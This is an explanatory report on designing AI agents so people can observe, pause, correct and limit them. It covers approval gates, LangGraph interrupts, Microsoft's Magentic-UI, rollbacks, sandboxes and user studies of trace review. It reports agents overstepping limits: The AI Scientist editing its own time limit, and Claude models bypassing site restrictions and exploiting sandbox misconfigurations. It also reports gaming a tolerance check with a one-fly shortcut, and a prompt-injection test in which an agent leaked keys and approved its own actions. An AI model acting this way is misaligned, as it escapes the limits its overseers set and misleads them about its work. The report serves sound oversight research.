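# Designing AI agents so that people can observe, correct and constrain their work

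## What does it mean to oversee an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. A chatbot replies with text, and the person reading it decides what to do next. An agent can run commands, edit files, fill in web forms or send messages, and it may take dozens of these actions before it reports back. People use agents to write and repair software, search the web and analyse data.

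Agents make mistakes, and some of them alter or destroy things that people need. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) defines oversight as the work of supervising agents so that people can recognise and deal with the agents' failures. The overseer is often the person who wanted the task done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this double role strains users, who must grant permissions, judge whether each step is safe and foresee what it might lead to while trying to do their own work.

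### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the mechanism behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It is a loop:

1. The software around the model assembles a prompt, which contains the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder.
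3. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final message.

Everything between the user's request and the final message counts as one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. The final message may be one sentence, and the larger output is whatever the tool calls changed.

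Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works the same way. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user types "fix the failing tests". The agent might then run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit the code and run the tests again. The user doesn't specify any of these steps. The model picks each one after reading the result of the previous one, so nobody has the full list at the start.

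The model in an AI agent only produces text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates authority. The harness is the software around the model. It builds the prompt, handles credentials, runs the tool calls and applies the limits on them. The environment is whatever the tool calls act on, such as a folder of files or a company's server. A request to delete a file does nothing until the harness carries it out, so a person or a program can still refuse it before then.

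### Delegating judgment as well as work

Someone who checks a chatbot's answer judges one text before any action has been taken. With an agent, the model turns a goal into a plan, then carries out the plan through tool calls that make changes. Errors can enter at both steps. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does. The gap exists because users delegate the judgment about how to do a task along with the task itself.

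Sakana AI, a software company, tested The AI Scientist, its system for automating research. The testers set a time limit on experiments and did not tell the system it could change the limit. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, though it should have tried to make the experiments faster.

An agent can also use its discretion badly in ways that don't show in the result. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on data about fruit flies. The agents had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off, which meant computing an average for each fly and then averaging across the group. One agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the agent's numbers fell within the permitted tolerance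 and it passed. The laboratory's lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the team found the problem only by reviewing the steps.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch an AI system's errors. They say testing before release cannot make up for this, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take.

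### An example: "clean up old branches"

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, and a branch is a separate line of work within it. In Git, the most common system for managing repositories, each programmer has local branches on their own machine and shares some by copying them to a server. Deleting a local branch does not delete the server's copy, which colleagues may depend on.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

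Anthropic calls the deletion irreversible, which is a little too strong. According to *Remote Branches*, a chapter of Git's online handbook, the command removes only a pointer, and the server generally keeps the data until it next clears out unused material. Until then, the branch is often easy to recover, provided somebody notices that it has gone.

The agent in this run lacked context, meaning the facts that determine whether an action is right in a particular situation. It didn't know which branches the user had in mind or who else was using them. Nothing it did was incompetent or malicious. Its commands were valid, and deleting branches is a reasonable reading of the request.

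A person could have stepped in at five points.

| Position | What the person can see | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The request and the agent's settings | Write "local branches only", or forbid deletions on the server |
| At the plan | The intended steps, in words | Correct the reading of "old branches" |
| At the command | The exact command and the branch names in it | Refuse it |
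| During execution | Commands and results as they appear | Stop the deletions that have not yet run |
| Afterwards | The trace (the record of plan, actions and results) and the state of the server | Restore the branches, if the data is still there |

Before the run, a user can constrain the agent through the wording of the request or through settings. Adding "local" to the request removes the ambiguity, but the model still has to follow the instruction. In a long session, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary once it outgrows the amount of text the model can read at once, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions can get lost. A permission rule allows or forbids a class of actions without asking anyone, and it doesn't depend on how the model reads the request. However, someone must foresee the danger and write the rule.

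A plan helps only to the extent that it specifies what the agent will do. "Delete merged branches on the server" would alert most programmers, but a user could approve "Remove stale branches" in good faith because it is as ambiguous as the original request.

Before an agent runs a command, the harness can show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse that one action. By this point, the command is unambiguous. The Git command to delete a server branch called serverfix is `git push origin --delete serverfix`, in which "push" and "origin" both indicate the server. A user who knows Git would notice this, but one who doesn't would see only a plausible command containing the word "delete". Even an expert can't tell from the command whether a colleague added work to serverfix yesterday. Approval prompts also become less effective as they multiply, because people who answer many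 of them stop reading closely. In current versions of Claude Code, an automated check makes most of these decisions by default, and users who want to approve commands themselves must switch modes.

Once the command is running, the user can press a key to cancel it. Cancelling saves some branches if the agent deletes them one at a time, but probably none if a single command names them all. Afterwards, the user might try Claude Code's undo function, which returns a run to a saved state called a checkpoint. Checkpoints cover changes to files on the user's machine but not to remote systems, so someone who knows how to recover the branches from Git would have to restore them.

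### Three practices, and what each position can reveal

Passi and Singh divide oversight into three practices. *Steering* takes place before execution and includes setting limits and working on the plan with the agent. *Real-time monitoring* means watching the run, approving or refusing intermediate steps and stopping the agent if necessary. *Post-hoc auditing* means working out afterwards what the agent did and whether it did it properly.

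Experienced users do all three, though very unevenly. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 software developers in the summer of 2025. The developers configured their agents in advance (one kept a list of things the agent must never delete) and drafted plans with them. They talked most about reviewing finished work and rarely watched an agent while it ran. The researchers suggest this was because the developers cut their work into small tasks that finished quickly, leaving little to watch. Twelve of the 17 worked at one large technology company, so the interviews show how some heavy users work but not how common each habit is.

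Several of the developers also treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. One said that he looked at the plan and did not care what happened in between. This is risky because a sound plan can lead to a destructive command. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) describes a user's report that the agent in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, ran `rmdir /s /q d:\` while clearing a project's cache of temporary files. That command deletes everything on the D: drive. The step "clear the project cache" was harmless. The error was in the command's argument, the part that names what to act on, which did not yet exist when the plan was written. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a similar accident, in which the agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped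 it. Both are press or user reports of single events, but they are enough to show that approving a plan is not the same as approving the commands that follow from it.

In the branch case, by contrast, the command did exactly what the agent intended, but the agent had misread the request, so the error was easiest to catch in the request or the plan. In the fruit fly case, the request and the result both looked fine, and only the record of the steps revealed the shortcut. An overseer who checks only one of these places, however carefully, will miss whole classes of error.

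### Why a pause button is not enough

When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", on the grounds that the agent asks permission before consequential actions and that users can interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh quote the line as a compact version of the belief they want to correct, namely that a person with a stop button is thereby overseeing the agent. They argue that effective oversight has four conditions:

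- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. In the branch case, that includes knowing that the agent can reach the server at all.
- **Observation:** the user can see and interpret what the agent is doing, including the intermediate steps.
- **Control:** the user can direct and limit the agent, for instance by forbidding certain actions.
- **Timely intervention:** the user can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the run before errors compound.

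The last condition depends on the other three. In the branch case, the only warning before the deletion was that the agent listed the branches on the server, which changes nothing and looks like routine preparation. To prevent the deletion with a pause button, the user would have had to be watching, to notice that the list came from the server, and to guess that a deletion would come next.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to justify stepping in. They intervene too late if noticing, interpreting and reacting take longer than the time between the cue and the failure. That time can be short. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At an even rate, a user who needed ten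 seconds to understand the screen and stop the agent would have lost more than 4,000 files.

A stop control is worth having, but it is weak evidence of effective oversight. Zhu and Cai likewise call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Passi and Singh find that builders of the systems they have looked at tend to provide for intervention, and sometimes control, but neglect knowledge and observation. They explain that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

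A company that wanted to prevent another branch deletion would face three questions. The first is whether oversight must be designed into an agent from the start or can be added to one the company already runs. People who build and study agents disagree about this. The second is what happens when the tools and checks are context-blind, meaning that they act or judge without the facts the decision depends on. The third is whether oversight is worth the effort and expense. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, raises the same concern about the expense of supervising systems that are sold on their ability to work alone.

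## What must be built so that a person can stop, correct and limit an agent?

An agent acts only through its harness, so most of the tools for stopping, correcting and limiting it belong in the harness or the environment. A pause button is easy to add to a screen, but the code behind it is harder to write because it has to save a half-finished task, send someone a question, wait as long as the answer takes and resume from the right place.

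### Pausing an agent and starting it again

LangGraph is a framework for building agents, made by the company LangChain. A LangGraph program is a graph of nodes. Each node does one piece of work, such as calling the model or running a tool, and passes on shared data called the state. In an agent, the state normally holds the conversation so far, including the tool calls the model has requested and their results. The *Interrupts* page of LangChain's documentation explains how to pause such a program to wait for a person.

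One of its examples is an agent that sends email. The programmer builds an approval gate into the email tool by calling a function, `interrupt`, just before the line that sends the message. The model can request the tool as usual, but every request now stops at that line. A safe pause then has five steps:

1. **Save the run.** A component called a checkpointer writes the state to storage under an identifier, the thread ID. The state must include the history and the pending action, and the plan if the agent has one.
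2. **Notify a person.** LangGraph returns the proposed recipient, subject and text to the program that started the agent. That program has to show them to someone. LangGraph sets no deadline and waits indefinitely.
3. **Accept an answer.** The person can approve the email, refuse it or change it, for instance by correcting the subject line. The program passes the answer back with the same thread ID.
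4. **Check that the world has not changed.** If the meeting has moved since the agent wrote the email, the approval is out of date.
5. **Continue without repeating anything.** The agent should send this email once and should not redo earlier work.

LangGraph handles most of the first three steps. It has no built-in version of the fourth, and LangChain's instructions include no check between the person's answer and the action. A programmer who wants the check has to write it, and it matters more the longer an agent may wait for an answer. For the branch deletion, the software could record what each branch contains when it asks for approval, compare that with the server when the answer arrives, and ask again if a colleague has added work in between.

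LangChain gives the most warnings about the fifth step. When a run resumes, LangGraph restarts the whole node instead of continuing from the line where it stopped, so any code before the `interrupt` runs again. If a tool adds a "pending approval" entry to a log before asking for permission, each resumption adds another entry. LangChain recommends placing such actions after the `interrupt` or in a separate node. Otherwise they should be idempotent, which means that doing them twice has the same result as doing them once. For example, a tool could set a customer's status to "pending" instead of adding a new record.

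Two other mistakes are harder to notice, because a reviewer who only checks that the code contains an approval gate would miss them. The first is wrapping the pause in a general error handler. LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, the signal that programs normally use to report errors, so the handler catches it and the program may carry on without pausing. The second is letting a tool that asks several questions skip or reorder them when its code reruns. LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order, so a "yes" meant for one action can be applied to another.

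Refusing an action does not end the run either. In the email example, the tool returns the text "Email cancelled by user" to the model, which processes it like any other tool result. The agent might then ask the user what was wrong, or look for another way to deliver the message. A person needs a separate control to stop the agent altogether.

An agent that pauses for a person's approval can't resume its work if its state wasn't saved. LangChain's short examples keep the state in the computer's memory, where it disappears when the program stops, and the company advises using a database for real use. Without one, a crash or software update during the wait erases the state, so the approval can't be matched to the paused work. Starting again under a new thread ID produces an empty state. The agent then has only the original request to work from, and because the model chooses each step afresh,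 it may take a different route. It also has no record of the emails it already sent or the records it already created, and may well produce them again.

### Magentic-UI: a system built around intervention

An `interrupt` takes effect only where a programmer has placed one. A user may also want to change the plan before work starts, or step in at a moment the programmer didn't foresee. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that allows both. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, divides the task among subagents. One controls a web browser, another writes and runs code, and another reads files. The software treats the user as another member of the team, so the Orchestrator can also assign them a step, such as solving the puzzle that a website uses to keep out bots.

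Work begins with what the team calls co-planning. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question. Otherwise it drafts a plan in which each step has a title, details and the name of the subagent responsible. The user can rewrite the steps directly or ask for changes in the chat, and nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. If the Orchestrator later decides the plan no longer works, it drafts a new one and asks for approval again.

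A plan on the screen gives the user control only if the software follows it. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the plan as a list of sentences rather than a computer program, which would be more flexible but which most users couldn't read. Anyone can edit the list, but it cannot express branches or parallel steps. A subagent can also take several actions within one step, and the team often saw subagents do more than the step described. An accepted plan therefore limits the agent much less than it appears to, and the user still needs some control over the individual actions.

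During the run, the interface shows the agent's browser live. The user can pause the agent at any time or take control immediately by clicking in the browser. In the paper's example, an employee asks for a seat on tomorrow's shuttle to work, takes over the browser to choose a different seat and then lets the agent continue. This requires the user and the agent to share one browser session, because a seat chosen in a separate session would not appear in the agent's. The agent also has to find out what the user did, and Magentic-UI relies partly on the user for this, showing a notice that asks them to tell the agent about any changes they made.

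Before the agent acts, an approval gate called ActionGuard checks the proposed action. The developers have labelled every type of action in advance. Uploading a file is "always irreversible" and needs the user's approval, while scrolling down a page is "never irreversible" and goes ahead without it. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", so a separate language model determines whether that particular click needs approval.

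Users can run several tasks in parallel, each with its own team of agents and saved state. A red dot marks any task that is waiting for an answer. When a task ends, the user can check the answer against the recorded actions and screenshots or ask follow-up questions. If a question needs further work, the Orchestrator drafts a new plan. But Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that participants missed small but important errors in the record.

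### How well it worked

Mozannar and colleagues first tested whether help from a user made the agents more successful. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that can require web browsing, reading files and running code. Without a user, Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly. They then added a simulated user, a language model that commented on the plan and replied when the agents asked for help.

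| Set-up | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | None |
| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user with the same model and a human-written solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |

These are large gains for few requests, but the simulated user did more than answer requests. It also gave feedback on the plans and could supply the final answer when the agents failed to produce one, which the version with the solution plan did in 18% of tasks. That plan often contained the answer, and the simulated user gave it away in 6% of tasks despite instructions to guide the agents only indirectly. Real users can step in at any time, not only when asked, so Mozannar and colleagues consider the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback. However, real users rarely have a written solution in front of them. The experiment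 is good evidence that an informed user can rescue a struggling agent through these controls, but it did not test whether a user would stop a harmful action. The tests date from April and May 2025, and newer models would need less help on questions like these.

The team then watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. The participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. They gave the system 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five of the 12 said they would like to use it often.

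The participants' complaints are more useful to builders than the score. Seven participants edited the plan before the run, mostly to add preferences that the agent could not have known. For three participants, the agent then failed to apply changes to the plan. When the software asked for approval, four wanted to be able to answer "yes, but with this change" as well as "yes" or "no". LangGraph's email example has that option, which takes only a few extra lines of code. Several participants found it excessive to have to approve the new plan after requesting a change. Four also wanted to go back to a completed step, change it and run the task again from there.

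### What a rollback can and cannot undo

Returning an agent to an earlier step is called a rollback, and it requires the software to have saved a checkpoint at that step. A checkpoint is enough for the recipe task, because the agent can collect the recipes again and overwrite the old list. But restoring a checkpoint doesn't cancel the pizza order. It also removes the agent's record of the order, so the agent would order a second pizza if it ran the step again. A safe rollback therefore also needs a log of outside actions that the rollback doesn't erase, so that the agent or the user can see what has already happened.

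Some actions can be undone completely, some can only be compensated for, and some are final. Compensating for an action means taking a further action that makes up for some of the damage but doesn't restore the earlier situation.

| Action | What can be done afterwards |
|---|---|
| Edit a file that has a saved earlier version | Undo it by restoring that version |
| Delete a branch on a server | Undo it, but only until the server clears out the data |
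| Book a hotel room | Compensate by cancelling, perhaps for a fee |
| Pay the wrong supplier | Compensate by asking for a refund, which the supplier may refuse |
| Email a confidential document to a stranger | Nothing that removes it from the stranger's knowledge |

As the branch shows, an action can move from one group to another over time. Its group also depends on what precautions the user has taken. For example, deleting a folder is much less serious if it was backed up last night than if it was never backed up.

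This is why an approval gate should depend on whether an action can be reversed more than on the name of the tool. An agent uses the same browser tool to click "next page" and "pay now". In the Microsoft study, six of the 12 participants thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart, and four specifically wanted it before a payment. A gate that treated every click the same would either require approval for both actions or let the payment through without it. The same problem exists on the command line, where one delete command can clear a cache or, as in the Antigravity incident, wipe a whole drive.

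Tool names can also make an action look safer than it is. A tool that fetches web pages can send data out as well as read it, because a web address can contain text, and whoever runs the site receives that text. If an agent fetches an address containing a customer's password, it discloses the password, and a rollback cannot undo that.

Besides the tool's name, a gate that takes account of all this needs the target of the action, whether a copy exists and who else depends on the target. Zhu and Cai point out that a structured tool call helps here, because it names an operation and its arguments in a form that software can check before the call runs. A click on a point of the screen doesn't specify either, which is why Magentic-UI needs a language model to judge clicks. This also suggests giving an operation such as deleting a server branch its own tool, with the branch's name as an argument,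 so that a simple rule can catch it. If the agent deletes branches by typing commands into a general-purpose terminal, the rule has to interpret the command first.

Developers can also redesign tools so that more actions can be undone. A delete tool can move files to a trash folder, and an email tool can save a draft or hold each message for a few minutes. The user can then correct mistakes afterward, and the agent can ask for approval less often, which saves the user waiting and attention.

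Whether an agent's action needs approval should depend on how much harm it could do and how likely someone is to spot a mistake in time, as well as on whether it can be reversed. A thumbs-up to a colleague can't be taken back once they've seen it, but it could do so little harm that nobody needs to approve it. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet is easy to correct, but by the time someone notices it, a manager may have used it to set next year's budget.

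### Limits the agent is told about and limits the system enforces

Approvals and rollbacks deal with one action at a time. A user can also set limits in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should specify rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions before an agent starts, then inspect what it did and revise them for the next run. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group.

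She could write "never discuss unpublished work with journalists" in the agent's instructions. The model would probably follow this most of the time, but it might fail to recognise a journalist. Or she could have the harness hold every message to an address outside the university until she approves it. That rule doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but it is much cruder than what she meant. It would hold harmless notes to outside collaborators and let through a message to a colleague who then forwards it to a newspaper. Enforced rules are usually crude in this way, because software can reliably apply only limits expressed in terms of addresses, files and commands, while people care about things like confidentiality.

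A permission rule in the harness requires code that intercepts every tool call, compares it with the rules and then allows it, refuses it or asks the user. Magentic-UI has such a rule for websites. Users can list the sites that the agent may visit, and if it needs another, the software shows the exact address, the page title and the agent's reason, and asks for approval. A rule that blocks an action through one tool can leave it possible through another. For example, forbidding the file tool to open a folder achieves little if the agent can read the same folder with a terminal command.

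Agents sometimes find ways around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites and systems in ways nobody intended. The company sorts them into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get around limits in a tool that fetches web pages. A URL shortener replaces a web address with a short one that redirects to it, so checking only the short address does not reveal where it leads. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

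A Korean-language summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that the detailed cases arose in ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and form-filling. In most of them, the model could not finish the task as given and worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures, so limits that exist only in the instructions are worth writing carefully. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, a limit that does not depend on the model understanding or agreeing with it.

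A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent's commands run. It enforces limits at a lower level than a permission rule, so the agent can't reach files or networks outside the sandbox, however it phrases a command. Magentic-UI runs its code and its browser in containers, which are isolated compartments within a computer. The browser is separate from the user's own and starts without any saved passwords or logged-in accounts, so even if the agent is tricked into opening the user's bank website, it won't be logged in.

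Mozannar and colleagues tested these protections with 24 attacks of their own design. Some asked the agent directly to do something risky. Others used fake update notices, or prompt injection, in which text on a web page contains instructions meant for the agent. With the default settings, none of the attacks succeeded. When the researchers disabled the protections, prompt injection got the agent to send out the private keys that give access to other computers, and to create a new access key for an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It also got the agent to log in to Magentic-UI's web interface and approve its own actions.

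The last result is the most useful for a designer because it shows that an approval gate works only if something other than the gate keeps the agent from reaching the place where people give approval. The test is limited because the same team built the system and wrote the attacks. It also compared the default version with one whose protections were disabled, so it does not show how much each protection contributed.

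A sandbox also has to be set up correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports on a later review of the company's recent internal evaluations. The review found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration errors that models had made use of, though none compromised outside systems. The weak point in both accounts was the set-up, which a developer can test before a run by trying to reach a forbidden site from inside the sandbox.

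Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. That work can tempt people to switch off the controls. Claude Code has a setting that does this, with a name that begins with "dangerously", and Anthropic considers it unsafe in most situations.

A sandbox also doesn't help with actions that the agent needs permission to take. An agent that tidies a shared repository must be able to reach the server, and a sandbox that allows the connection also allows deletions over it, so the limit has to be set on the server. A company that wanted to prevent another branch deletion could protect its important branches there, so that the server rejects any request to delete them, and give the agent an account that can't remove the protection. The agent could still misread "clean up old branches" and issue the command, but the server would not delete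 the protected branches.

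## What must a person be shown to find an agent's mistakes?

Approval gates and server rules can stop an agent from taking a forbidden action, but they don't help when it does permitted work badly, such as by putting a wrong price in a report. Someone has to notice that kind of mistake, and people usually look for it in the trace.

### Why the record is hard to read

Agents' traces are long. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, had to find which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. A user might well find the answer faster than they could check it by reading the log.

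A summary is quicker to read, but it leaves out steps, and the mistake may be in one of them. The biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed also had agents label a fly's leg movements as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). Tracking software records the position of each leg tip in every frame of a video. The agent converts these positions into speeds, smooths them and labels a leg as "stance" when its speed is below 20 millimetres per second. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent must also line up the speeds with a second file that marks the walking frames.

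The laboratory's lead researcher had a quick check for this work. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their curves on a plot should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something went wrong early in the analysis. But he also described an error this check would miss. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one, so if an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label can shift by one frame. The code still runs and the curves still alternate, so the plot looks right. A summary such as "classified leg movements during walking" would fit the faulty run as well as a correct one. To find the error, someone has to look at the step that matches up the frame numbers.

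The single-fly shortcut in the laboratory's other task was just as hard to see from the result. Asking the agent to explain itself does not reliably reveal such mistakes. Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

Many products don't give users a detailed trace. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of deployed agents, covers 30 prominent products. Ten gave users detailed action traces with the model's reasoning visible. Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of the tool calls. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. For many of the business products, it was unclear from public information whether a customer could inspect an individual run.

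By contrast, 20 of the 30 documented a way to pause or stop the agent. That fits Passi and Singh's complaint that builders give people ways to intervene before they give them ways to observe. The figures cover only public documentation at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so some may show more than their documentation mentions, and some may have changed since.

### What people miss in an ordinary trace

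Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

The first study used the pizza, tuna and aquarium tasks. Participants could change the plan, step in and try again, so the results measure what the person and the agent achieved together. The counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

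| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items added, but the cart held two |
| Collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually failed to scroll down to a relevant section |
| Work out the savings from aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent most often guessed the youth price when it couldn't find it |

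In the pizza case, the participant read the agent's log and believed it, but the log was wrong. Reading it more carefully would not have helped, because only the browser showed what was in the cart.

The agent guessed the youth price in six of the aquarium runs. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two participants discovered this, one through a question from Magentic-UI and the other by happening to watch at the right moment.

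Some participants saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed odd, so they could catch an absurd price but would miss a wrong price that looked plausible.

It was also hard to define a wrong answer. Aquarium prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average, another the maximum and the third the weekend price. Neither an agent nor a checker could have known which price was right without asking the user.

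### Three ways to shorten the trace

For the second study, the team designed three summaries of a finished run:

- **Flowchart** showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation** explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots.
- **Specification** listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one completed, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For a museum membership, for example, it might list the assumption that the family would bring no guests.

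Participants judged whether answers to web research questions were correct. With each design, they saw two wrong answers and one right one, and could always open the full trace. They could also answer "not enough information", which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

| Design | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
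| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart did worst on wrong answers, and participants' explanations suggest why. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that the agent visited the right website and searched the staff directory, as a sensible person would, but not that it misread an entry there. Specification shifts attention to whether the answer meets each condition, and it can show that the agent never found a piece of information. One participant said the other two designs conveyed confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any".

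The ranking is tentative because Flowchart and Specification differed by six judgments out of 23 on wrong answers, and each design had its own set of questions, so the mistakes under Specification may have been easier to spot. Specification was also the slowest design, and participants went back to the original trace more often with it because they had lost track of the agent's steps.

### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

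The final interface put the specification and the trace on one screen and linked them. Clicking a requirement scrolled to the matching text and screenshot and highlighted the relevant part. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether the agent had met it, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages against the spread of individual results:

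g = c × (new average − old average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual results typically lie from their average, and c is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the old interface and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference of 41 seconds is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which gives an effect size of −0.65 after the correction. The researchers treated an effect size of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

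| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all judgments | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when a participant found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when a participant missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

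Accuracy rose by two judgments, from 35 correct out of 48 to 37. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole gain came from correct answers, of which they rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one. So the new interface helped people find errors sooner but did not help them find more.

The increase in confidence is the more worrying result, because someone who accepts an answer but has doubts may check it again before relying on it. The new interface seems to have removed some of those doubts in cases where they were justified. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks made people more confident. They made the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, it got a tick.

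The study can establish little with only 12 participants, as its confidence intervals show. Each interval is a range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. For accuracy, the range runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study doesn't rule out an effect of the interface. The range for faster error-finding includes zero, and the range for misplaced confidence barely excludes it. Those two results also come from subsets of the judgments, in which the same person may appear several times.

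The study is good evidence that experienced users can accept a wrong answer because the steps look sensible. It is too small to estimate reliably how often this happens or how much a given screen helps. That would take many more participants, including some who don't work in technology. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

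### Using a model to point out the decisions

Another approach is to have a second model read the record and pick out the few decisions that the user should check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this model a monitor and presents AgentMonBench, a benchmark for monitors with three sets of 100 examples from software work.

*SpecGAP* tests whether a monitor can find choices that the instructions left open. The researchers deleted about five requirements from each task document and left the finished code unchanged. The monitor has to find the choices in the code that the document no longer specifies. One example is the rule for scoring unanswered questions in a test of AI models. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 72 right, while model B answers all 100 and gets 80 right. A wins by 90% to 80% if the program skips unanswered questions,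 but B wins by 80% to 72% if it counts them as wrong.

*SilentSwap* leaves the document complete and changes the code. Each example contains five silent defects, errors that contradict the document but leave the code looking complete and pass the program's existing tests.

*FeedbackTrace* uses real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Each record stops just before the user objected to something, such as a clean-up step that risked deleting saved data. The monitor doesn't see the objection and has to identify the decision that prompted it.

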